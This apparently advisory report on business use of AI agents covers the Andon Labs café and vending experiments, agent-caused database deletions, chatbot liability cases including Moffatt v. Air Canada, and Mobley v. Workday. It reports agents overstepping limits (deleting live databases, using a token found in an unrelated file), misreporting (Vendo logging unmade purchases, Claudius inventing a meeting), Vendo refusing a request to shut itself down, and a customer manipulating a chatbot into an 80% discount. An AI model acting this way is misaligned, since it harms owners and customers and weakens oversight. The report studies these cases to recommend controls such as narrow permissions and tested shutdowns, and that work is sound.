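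The office machine kept running after the second report. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said in June 2026 that he doubted humans could run it much better, but he gave no figures (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). A test at about the same time had more mixed results. Around 25 Fortune journalists asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference and tried to trick it. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, which Claudius might well have believed. But it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and bought everything in a rush the night before the conference.

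### Eggs for a café with no stove

In mid-April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an AI agent running on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee. The company told Mona to run the place profitably, be friendly, work out the details and ask for new tools if it needed them. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Mona then arranged contracts for electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers.

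Mona was much worse at buying things. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and when the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches made with fresh ones. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see these purchases, along with 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Mona ordered too much bread on some days and missed the bakeries' deadline on others, when the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory, which makes Mona forget orders it has already placed.

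By May the café had sold a little over $5,700 worth of food and drink, and less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000. Brooks points out that much of the spending was on one-time setup costs, so these figures did not yet prove that the café was trading badly. Later figures are harder to explain that way. In June a screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left from 300,000 (about $28,000), according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). In November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, found that on many of those days running the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in.

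By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the barista Kajetan Grzelczak noticed a change in Mona. It had been relaxed about most things, but now it counted stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. It still arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, though the driver had no key, and booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff.

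Petersson told Fortune that Sweden's labor authorities had inspected the café and that it passed. Lichtenberg repeats this without saying what the inspectors examined or when. The claim may well be true, but it comes from the company, and an inspection of working conditions would provide little evidence about Mona's purchasing. Brooks also reports that Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned on in Swedish workplaces. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), another partly AI-written entry in its incident database, does little to settle the matter, because its summary reports no direct harm so far but its explanation refers to violations of labor rights.

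### People who never agreed to take part

The baristas knew from the first line of the job advertisement that they would be working for an AI, but the police and the suppliers had not chosen to deal with one. Mona applied for the outdoor seating permit through a police website and attached a sketch of the street, which it had never seen. The police sent the sketch back for revision. When Mona got an order wrong, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY".

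Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, argues that it is unethical to run experiments that "steal time from people" in this way, and wants a person to approve any outbound action that affects others. Andon Labs seems not to have answered this directly. A few days later, Hanna Petersson told the Associated Press that the company wanted to find out what ethical questions arise when AI employs people and runs a business, which explains why the café exists but hardly addresses the concerns of someone who objects to being part of the test.

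Human café owners also send in bad sketches and panic about orders, and a supplier may tolerate some of that from a paying customer. But a person who writes five apologetic emails loses an hour of their own time, which discourages the habit. An agent can write them for a few cents, while the clerk at the bakery still has to read all five. If a thousand small businesses used agents like Mona, wholesalers and permit offices would be doing much of those businesses' checking for free.

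Approving every outgoing message would be a heavy burden for an owner who delegated in order to stop writing emails. Most of the trouble came from first contacts, official applications and repeated corrections, so requiring approval for those would address much of Willison's objection. Some public services already require a person to identify themselves. The police website did not require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedes use to sign in to official services. If it had, a person would have had to sign in and might have looked at the sketch.

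### A key left in a file

An agent that runs computer systems can do more damage in a few seconds than Mona's napkin purchases did. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's AI agent, which builds and operates software. Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. The freeze evidently had not removed the agent's ability to alter live data.

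A case from April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and its hosting company described it. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login credential did not match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It needed a token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. It then used the token to send a single command to Railway, the hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The command erased the firm's live database and its backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

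Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and said he had no idea it could delete anything. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project, but the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and the easiest route produced the most powerful token. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion by a direct software command took effect at once.

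Railway knew about that difference. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the website and pointed to the documentation, which described the command as permanent. That is fair warning for a programmer who reads documentation, but an agent in the middle of a repair may never check it.

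So the loss depended on a token the agent could read, far more access than the token's purpose required, a delete command with no undo, and backups that the same command could reach. Changing any one of these would have prevented the loss or made it much smaller. PocketOS could have kept the token elsewhere. Only Railway could change how the command worked, and Tom's Hardware reported that it has since delayed all deletions by 48 hours.

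PocketOS got its data back from copies that Railway keeps in case of fires and hardware failures, but owners cannot count on this. A children's science education business in Atlantic Canada later asked Railway for the same help in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Someone or something had run a command that deletes tables inside the database, and the business had no backup of its own. Railway's staff replied that the cases were very different because PocketOS had lost a whole storage volume, the kind of event Railway's safeguards cover.

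### Why a permission is stronger than an instruction

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause, but this one suggests that the rules were in the agent's instructions and failed to stop it.

The model weighs an instruction in its prompt against all the other text it is reading, such as the task, an error message or a customer's plea, and any of these can override it. The instruction can also drop out of memory, as Luna's handbook did, or be too vague, like the word "excessively". A permission works differently because ordinary software checks it after the model has decided what to do. If the card has $200 left, the bank declines a $500 order whether the agent forgot the budget, misunderstood it or believed a forged letter.

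Even an agent that almost always follows a rule can be too unreliable if it acts often. Suppose it follows a rule 99.99% of the time and has 200 chances a day to break it. Over a 30-day month that is 6,000 chances, and if they are independent, the probability of at least one breach is 1 − 0.9999^6000, or about 45%. That risk is acceptable for a rule about greeting customers by name, but far too high for a rule against deleting the customer database.

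Permissions also survive a change of model like the one that altered Mona's habits. The limit on a payment card stays where it was.

Instructions are still useful for anything that needs judgment. Bank settings cannot account for the fact that a café without a stove has little use for eggs, and better prompts did reduce Claudius's unwise discounts. Permissions also cannot make an agent act. Mona broke no limit when it missed bread orders, so the remedy is an alarm that alerts a barista if no order has gone out by an hour before the deadline.

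Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own connection for agents, which offers a fixed set of tools, and concludes that an agent using it cannot go rogue. That conclusion is too strong. The fixed set prevents other kinds of action, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. Railway also has a commercial interest in customers choosing its tools.

### The controls and what they cost

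**The agent gets its own login for each system instead of the owner's, with permission only for its tasks.** Setup takes perhaps a day, and some tasks will fail at first because the agent lacks access it needs. Such a failure can lead the agent to look for another credential, as PocketOS's agent did. Narrow access therefore works only if the agent can't open any file, inbox or browser that contains a broader password or token.

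The simplest spending cap is a prepaid card with a fixed balance, which the agent cannot exceed. The card will occasionally decline an order, perhaps an urgent one, and it doesn't limit purchases on credit. An agent with a wholesaler's account can place orders that the owner isn't invoiced for until the end of the month, so the owner should ask the wholesaler to set a limit as well. The AI service needs its own cap, as the café's bills show.

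The obvious candidates for **approval gates** are irreversible acts such as deletions, contracts and large payments. Organizations should use gates sparingly, because each one takes up someone's attention and people who approve dozens of requests a day start to miss errors. The requests should also be intelligible. PocketOS's agent identified the volume by a string of letters and digits. An owner asked to approve the deletion of that string would not have known what it referred to, but would have refused a request to "delete the live customer database and its backups". Where possible, a delay with an undo button is better than a gate, since it needs no attention until something goes wrong.

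**Backups the agent cannot reach.** A backup stored with a different company, under a password the agent never had, would have protected both PocketOS and the Canadian business. It costs a monthly fee, and a business that backs up nightly can still lose a day's work. Someone should restore a file from the backup a few times a year to check that it works.

A useful record of an agent's decisions comes from the bank, the email server and the software that carries out the agent's commands, and the agent must not be able to edit it. The agent's own notes are not enough, because they can be false. Vendo recorded purchases it had not made, and in phase one Claudius's notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened. Storing the record costs little, but it will contain personal details of customers and staff, which the owner then has to protect.

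**The owner needs a tested way to stop the agent.** One of the Fortune journalists asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and it refused. The refusal may have been right, since a shop would not want any customer to be able to switch off its manager. But it shows why the owner must be able to stop the agent without its agreement, by freezing the card, disabling the logins and cancelling the tokens from outside. Orders already placed will still arrive after the agent stops, so staff must be able to carry on by hand, whereas Andon Market's staff could not take money when Luna was offline.

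### Limits for a shop with ten staff

The owner of a hypothetical kitchenware shop, which has ten staff and opens six days a week, wants an agent to reorder stock and answer customers. The amounts below are examples, and suitable ones would depend on the shop's margins.

| Task | The agent may do alone | A person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Buying stock | Reorder products the shop has bought before, up to $300 an order and twice the usual quantity | New products, new suppliers, larger orders |
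| Paying | Use a prepaid card that the owner tops up to $1,000 each Monday | Contracts, subscriptions and anything on credit |
| Customers | Answer questions and refund up to $40 a time, $200 a day in total | Larger refunds, reports of injury, exceptions to the returns policy |
| Suppliers and officials | Send repeat orders and one correction for each | First contacts, permit applications, further corrections |
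| Staff | Draft the rota and send messages between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. | Publishing the rota; anything about hiring, pay or discipline |
| Data | Read and add to stock and sales records | Any deletion (the agent has no access to payroll or backups) |

Suppose the agent handles 60 orders and 150 customer messages a week. At three minutes an order and two minutes a message, the owner would need eight hours to approve everything. If only ten orders and 15 messages fall outside the agent's limits, approving just those would take one hour. Mona's orders for eggs and canned tomatoes would have needed approval because each was the first order of a new product.

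The most the agent could waste in a week is $2,200, made up of $1,000 on the card and $1,200 in refunds. The owner might not have realized from the $40 figure that the refund limit is the looser of the two. If refunds normally come to $150 a week, a weekly cap of $300 would reduce the worst case to $1,300. Caps are much less useful against steady bad buying. Andon Café's balance fell by about $2,200 a week in its first three months, including setup costs, so an agent could stay within the original limits every week and still ruin the shop unless somebody checks the shelves and the bank balance.

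The card issuer, till software or email provider may already offer most of these limits as settings. The quantity rule might need a small script or a wholesaler willing to enforce it. If neither is available, the owner should treat that row as an instruction and lower the card balance to compensate.

The owner should then practise shutting the agent down on a quiet morning. A shift supervisor freezes the card and disables the agent's logins, and the staff run the shop without the agent until lunch. They may well discover that none of them knows the glassware supplier's order deadline.

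## Promises to customers: the Air Canada chatbot ruling

A $40 refund limit stops an agent from paying a customer more than that, but not from promising $400 in an email. Card limits and till settings do not block a promise, because it is only text, and a customer who relies on it may have a claim against the business. In the best-known ruling on such a claim, made in British Columbia in February 2024, Air Canada had to compensate a passenger for what its website chatbot had written about discounts for bereaved travelers.

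### A refund within 90 days

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for travel after a death in the immediate family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate if they submitted a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page of the website with a policy that excluded requests made after travel.

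Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). There was no evidence that they discussed claiming the reduced fare afterwards. Moffatt booked both flights at full price and applied for the refund on November 17. Moffatt was still emailing the airline in February, when a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct policy.

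Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the dispute to the tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result.

| What Moffatt had to prove | The tribunal's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It was selling a service to a consumer |
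| The information was untrue or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy page |
| Air Canada was careless | It did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers should not have to check one part of a website against another |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer | Moffatt had no reason to know that the policy page was right and the chatbot wrong |
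| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

The finding of carelessness rests on very little evidence. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used or how it had tested it, so the wrong answer went largely unexplained. A business that can show what it tested, and when, might be better able to defend itself against a claim of carelessness.

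Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. The separate-entity wording is the tribunal's paraphrase, though later accounts often attribute it to the airline. The airline's actual argument was broader and no better, since it would have freed the company from responsibility for its human staff too. The tribunal answered that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

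The airline also relied on its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers, but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. That defense failed for lack of evidence, so the ruling leaves open whether the terms would have helped.

Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare for the same flights. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02. The award seems to be $10 too low, because the two tickets listed in the decision add up to $1,640.36 and the tribunal used $1,630.36. Moffatt first applied the day before the flight home, so the request for that ticket came before travel, but the tribunal did not discuss this.

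### How far other courts agree

No court has to follow *Moffatt*. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court, and McKeen (2024), in *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*, puts its small claims limit at $5,000. The chatbot probably gave scripted answers, since Moffatt used it a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The tribunal did not have to consider a business's claim that its AI made up an answer nobody could have predicted.

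The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, did address that argument in May 2026. Someone had asked the chatbot on a beauty treatment company's website whether the two doctors who run the company, known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered an appointment, but neither doctor had that qualification. In further answers, the chatbot gave them two specialist titles that do not exist.

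The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and published the judgment. In its defense, the company pointed out that an outside firm had built the chatbot, and said the firm had trained it only on the company's own texts, which were accurate. The chatbot also worked autonomously, so no human had decided to give the false answers. The court held that the answers were still the company's own commercial conduct, because the company had put the chatbot into operation and had enough influence over it. As proof of that influence, the court cited two changes the company made after the association complained. The company had the chatbot answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that removed the word from replies.

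The court reasoned that patients were bound to ask about qualifications and that the company could have installed its filter before the launch, so promptly adding it afterward was not enough. The dispute continued because the company refused to sign a formal undertaking and pay €260 in costs. If the judgment stands, the company faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each further culpable violation. The court allowed an appeal, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final in June. Heaton's *You can't blame the AI* (2026) reports that a Munich court reached a similar result that month about Google's AI search summaries, which it treated as Google's own statements.

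The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result. A man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot repeated that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in that court. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court found that the provider had never intended to make such a promise, that Liang could not reasonably rely on it, and that the provider had displayed clear warnings and taken the usual technical precautions.

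This should give a small business little comfort, because Liang was using a general-purpose chatbot whose provider cannot check every answer in advance. A shop's agent answers questions about the shop, and the owner knows the refund policy and can test the agent on it in an afternoon. The Hamm court also rejected the argument that customers know AI makes mistakes. It thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and doubted that the company would have installed a chatbot that it expected patients to distrust.

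DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar American ruling as of June 2026. Under a California statute, AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though it can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. DLA Piper also suggests that courts may in effect be moving toward strict liability, meaning liability even without carelessness. That describes the Hamm case better than *Moffatt*, where the passenger had to prove carelessness, among other things.

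### When the promise is a contract

*Moffatt* was about false information, for which the remedy is compensation for the customer's loss. A customer who was promised a discount would usually prefer to argue that there is a contract, because a contract entitles them to the discount itself. On a large order, the difference between the two remedies can be thousands of dollars.

Software can make contracts. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Section 14 of West Virginia's version, which the state legislature publishes as *Automated transaction*, is typical. Under it, two programs can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program and a person can also form one, for instance when the person clicks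 a button knowing that this will complete the sale. An owner therefore cannot get out of a deal merely because they were asleep when the agent agreed to the price.

Section 14 only removes the objection that no human took part. It does not make every message from an agent binding, and ordinary contract law still determines whether there was an offer, whether the other side accepted it and what the terms were. The drafters were thinking of programs that stay within preset limits, such as a bookseller's order page, but they foresaw that later programs might act autonomously and left it to the courts to adapt.

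An employee's promise generally binds the business if the employee had actual or apparent authority to make it. A shop assistant has actual authority to do what the owner has told them to do, and apparent authority to do whatever the owner's conduct leads customers to reasonably believe the assistant may do. If the owner privately forbids discounts but puts the assistant behind the counter with a badge and a till, a customer who gets 10% off can usually keep the discount. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa would apply the same rule to chatbots, since a company gives its chatbot the company's branding and an official customer-service role, and customers can't check its instructions.

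However, apparent authority has to come from the owner's conduct. Neither a human assistant nor an AI agent can create it by saying "I'm allowed to give you 80% off".

Agency law fits AI agents imperfectly because software, unlike a human agent, cannot owe duties to anyone. An employee who gives away stock against orders breaches a duty to the employer, who can discipline or sue them. In many legal systems, a customer can also sue a human agent who falsely claimed to have authority. Neither the owner nor the customer can take these steps against software, so the owner can at most seek a remedy from the vendor.

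McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) avoids the problem by treating the chatbot as an instrument. It borrows an example from the Restatement, an influential summary of American case law, about a dog that fetches beer for its owner and starts making unauthorized trips. The dog is not an agent, but the owner still has to pay for the beer. Whether a chatbot can commit a business likewise depends on whether customers reasonably understand that the business has authorized it to make deals. This test is very close to the one for apparent authority, so the two approaches should give the same answer in most disputes.

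Proposals for reform differ mainly in how far they go. Hinojosa thinks courts can apply the existing doctrine of apparent authority without new statutes. The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue, as Heaton reports, that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that a company answers for AI-written text as it would for text by human writers. The European Parliament went much further in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Customers could then sue the robot itself, but it might have no money unless the law also required its owner to fund or insure it. Schneier and Sanders's proposal is simpler and keeps the claim against a business that can pay. Courts would still have to decide which promises go too far to bind the business, as they already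 do with employees.

### The BMW that a chatbot agreed to buy

Withdrawing an agent's offer can be awkward, as a case at BMW Toronto shows. Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell back a BMW that needed major repairs, and exchanged text messages with "Quinn" at the dealership. Quinn offered him C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his car loan. According to the Miami Herald, he did not know that Quinn was an AI chatbot. A salesperson then phoned to say that the offer was a mistake and that the dealership would pay C$20,000.

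Whether there was a contract depends on messages that the published accounts describe differently. The Miami Herald reports that Giacomelli accepted the offer. *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, an article from Ontario's association of used-car dealers (UCDA), says he asked for more, which in law rejects the original offer. According to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*, he asked for C$28,000, and Quinn allegedly replied that this "sounds reasonable" and invited him to come in that afternoon to "lock in" the deal. That reply could be an acceptance of the higher price, which would weaken the UCDA's argument, though the invitation suggests that a step remained. The UCDA also argues that Ontario law requires a signed written contract.

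No court had to decide, because the dealership honored the original offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it. The offer cost the dealership about C$7,000 more than it had wanted to pay. It would have been hard for the dealership to argue that the price was an obvious error, since a dealer might well offer to clear a customer's loan, and a human name made it reasonable to think a salesperson had approved the price.

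### Eighty percent off

In February 2026 the owner of a small British business described a more extreme case on Reddit. A chatbot had answered questions on the firm's website overnight for months without trouble. Then a customer spent about an hour with it, got it to demonstrate percentage calculations, and steered the conversation to discounts on an imaginary order. The chatbot offered 25% off. dev.ua reports that the customer bargained this up to 80%, ordered goods worth about £8,000, and threatened to sue when the owner canceled. According to Hinojosa, the chatbot had invented a discount code that the checkout rejected, so the customer paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments box. The owner refunded the deposit. Only the owner's side is public, and there is no report of a lawsuit.

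Suppose the goods had a list price of £8,000 and cost the trader £5,000. At 80% off, the customer pays £1,600 and the trader loses £3,400.

**Is there a contract?** In English law, prices on a website normally invite customers to make an offer. The customer makes the offer by ordering, and the trader accepts it by confirming the sale or sending the goods. On that view, the customer offered £1,600 and the trader refused. Taking a deposit automatically can look like acceptance, but the checkout had rejected the code, so it is hard to say the trader agreed to the discount. The customer's better argument is that the chatbot made the offer and the customer accepted it by ordering. This argument requires the chatbot to have had apparent authority to sell at a heavy loss, and a chat window offering help with the website is weak evidence of that.

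The customer almost certainly should have noticed the mistake. Courts generally do not let a buyer take advantage of a mistake that the buyer knew about, or in many places should have known about. In a 1939 English case, *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound instead of per piece, which made the skins about two-thirds cheaper than intended. The buyer must have realized this, so the seller did not have to deliver. Here the customer had to coax the chatbot for an hour and then saw the checkout reject the code. The trader has good reason to keep the transcript, which would be its best evidence.

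It is less clear whose mistake this was. The owner knew nothing about the offer, and the chatbot had not misread a price. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate, after asking what the programmer had known when writing the program. That approach works for software that follows fixed rules, but nobody programmed the 80% discount, so a court would probably find it easier to ask what the customer could reasonably believe about the chatbot's authority. The Hamm court left open whether a business is responsible for false statements that a user provokes with slanted questions.

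A claim like Moffatt's would not get the customer much either. Once the deposit is refunded, the customer has lost nothing, unless they turned down another supplier because of the offer. The trader would be in a far worse position if the chatbot had offered 15% in its first reply to a simple question about trade discounts. That would be a believable offer from an official source, and the trader should expect to honor it.

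Limits on both the order form and the chatbot would have prevented this. The checkout correctly rejected the code, but the order form then accepted a deposit from someone who plainly expected a different price. The form should take no money until the customer has confirmed the total. Ordinary software should also check each chatbot reply before it is sent and hold back any discount that is not on the owner's current list, much as the German clinic's filter removes a single word. Larger discounts can wait until the owner is awake to approve them.

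A notice beside the chat window could add that only the checkout can apply discounts. This is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because it tells customers what the chatbot has no authority to do. A crude version of the filter will also hold back harmless replies, such as one saying that a shirt is 80% cotton, and the customer will have to wait until nine in the morning for an answer.

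## Bought hiring software: Mobley v. Workday

A job applicant rejected by software usually gets a short email and can't tell whether a person, a fixed rule or a learned model made the decision. The business owner may not know either, if the business bought the screening tool and left it on its default settings. The applicant therefore has less evidence than a customer in a dispute with a chatbot, who can at least read what it promised.

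Mobley v. Workday, a federal lawsuit in San Francisco, is the leading American case on who is legally responsible for bought hiring software. More than 11,500 organizations use personnel software from Workday, a Californian company. Many of them are far bigger than a dental practice with 20 staff, but the same legal question arises when such a practice pays a monthly fee for software to rank its applicants.

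### More than 100 rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, so a reader could guess his race, sex and rough age from that line. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarizes his allegation that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and got none of them. He alleged that one application, sent at 12:55 a.m., was rejected by 1:50 a.m., and that another was for a Hewlett Packard job with much the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

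Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 for race, age and disability discrimination. He alleges that Workday's models learn from biased data and that the personality tests some employers required disadvantaged people with depression or anxiety. Workday denies wrongdoing. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the company says that its tools assess qualifications, not protected traits, and that its customers control how they sort, review and reject applicants.

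A hundred rejections in a row are a reason to examine the software, but they can't show what it did, because job applications usually fail. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, a person who sent 100 would get no offer about once in 2,700 times. Someone with only a 2% chance each time would get none about 13% of the time, even without discrimination. The 1:50 a.m. email suggests that a computer rejected Mobley, though the computer might have been applying a simple rule that the employer chose.

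### When a software vendor counts as an employer

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In July she allowed the central part of the new version to proceed. The federal discrimination laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and Lin held that this covers an outside business to which employers have delegated a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. The agent in this sense is Workday, the company, rather than the software it uses to do the job.

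Lin reasoned that if an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent, because the program has no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do take part in that decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know this. The lawyer accepted that an intentional discrimination claim against those employers would fail unless they knew. Lin concluded that if the vendor were not liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

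On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so none of this is a finding that Workday discriminated. Lin rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, though Mobley can ask to revive it if evidence of intent emerges.

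The federal bans on race, sex and disability discrimination in employment cover only employers with at least 15 employees, and the age law covers only those with at least 20. "Any agent" means an agent of an employer that size, so an applicant rejected by a shop with 12 staff probably can't use these laws against the shop or its vendor. State laws often cover smaller employers, and California's applies to those with five or more employees.

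### Disparate impact in numbers

Mobley's surviving claims allege disparate impact, which is unlawful discrimination through a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The applicant doesn't have to show that anyone intended to discriminate, but does have to show a significant disparity, identify a practice, and show that the practice caused the disparity.

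Suppose a tool screens 100 applicants aged 40 or over and 100 younger ones, and passes 30 of the older group and 50 of the younger. The ratio of their selection rates is 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to pass 40 older applicants to reach 0.8.

The 1978 guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age, so the ratio can be calculated in an age case, but the guidelines don't give it any authority there. Even where the guidelines apply, the ratio is only a rule of thumb, mainly because it doesn't account for the number of applicants.

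| Older applicants passing | Younger applicants passing | Ratio | Chance of a gap at least this big if the tool treats both groups alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.60 | About 65% |
| 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 | About 0.6% |
| 4,250 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.85 | Practically zero |

With ten applicants in each group, the tool fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap means almost nothing because passing one more older applicant would raise the ratio to exactly 0.8. The tool satisfies the rule with 10,000 in each group, even though the gap is certainly not due to chance. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance, and the guidelines allow for both problems.

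An employer can still try to justify a practice that produces a disparity. For race, sex and disability, it has to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The age law is more lenient and requires only a reasonable factor other than age. A restaurant could easily defend a driving test for delivery staff, but it would have much more trouble defending a score of 62 out of 100 from a model whose workings neither it nor the vendor can explain.

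A small employer will rarely have enough applicants to detect a disparity. A vendor with hundreds of customers could detect one easily by pooling their results, if it had the applicants' ages and was free to use them. This is one reason a statistical case is easier to bring against a vendor than against one small employer.

### From one applicant to 15,000

On May 16, 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go forward provisionally as a nationwide collective action that people with similar claims can opt into. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations". They qualify only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending a hire, and either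 passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically. One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Lin thought a "low" rating could count as being denied a recommendation.

This step's only immediate effect is that potential members receive notice of the lawsuit. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people uninformed. More than 15,000 people have joined.

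Several rulings followed in 2026. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, explains the March order on age claims, and Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, cover the June order on California law. By December 2026 the position was this:

| Issue | What the court has ruled | What remains unproven or undecided |
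|---|---|---|
| Vendor as agent | A vendor can be liable if employers delegate screening to its AI | Whether Workday's tools really do that screening |
| Age | Job applicants, not just employees, can claim disparate impact | Whether older applicants did worse because of the tools |
| California law | It can apply to tools that Workday runs from its Californian headquarters | Whether Workday broke it |
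| Suing as a group | The age claims may proceed together for now | Whether they stay together, and whether the race, sex, age and disability classes go ahead |

According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately. The plaintiffs asked for permission to sue as a class on September 14. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both matters on March 9, 2027.

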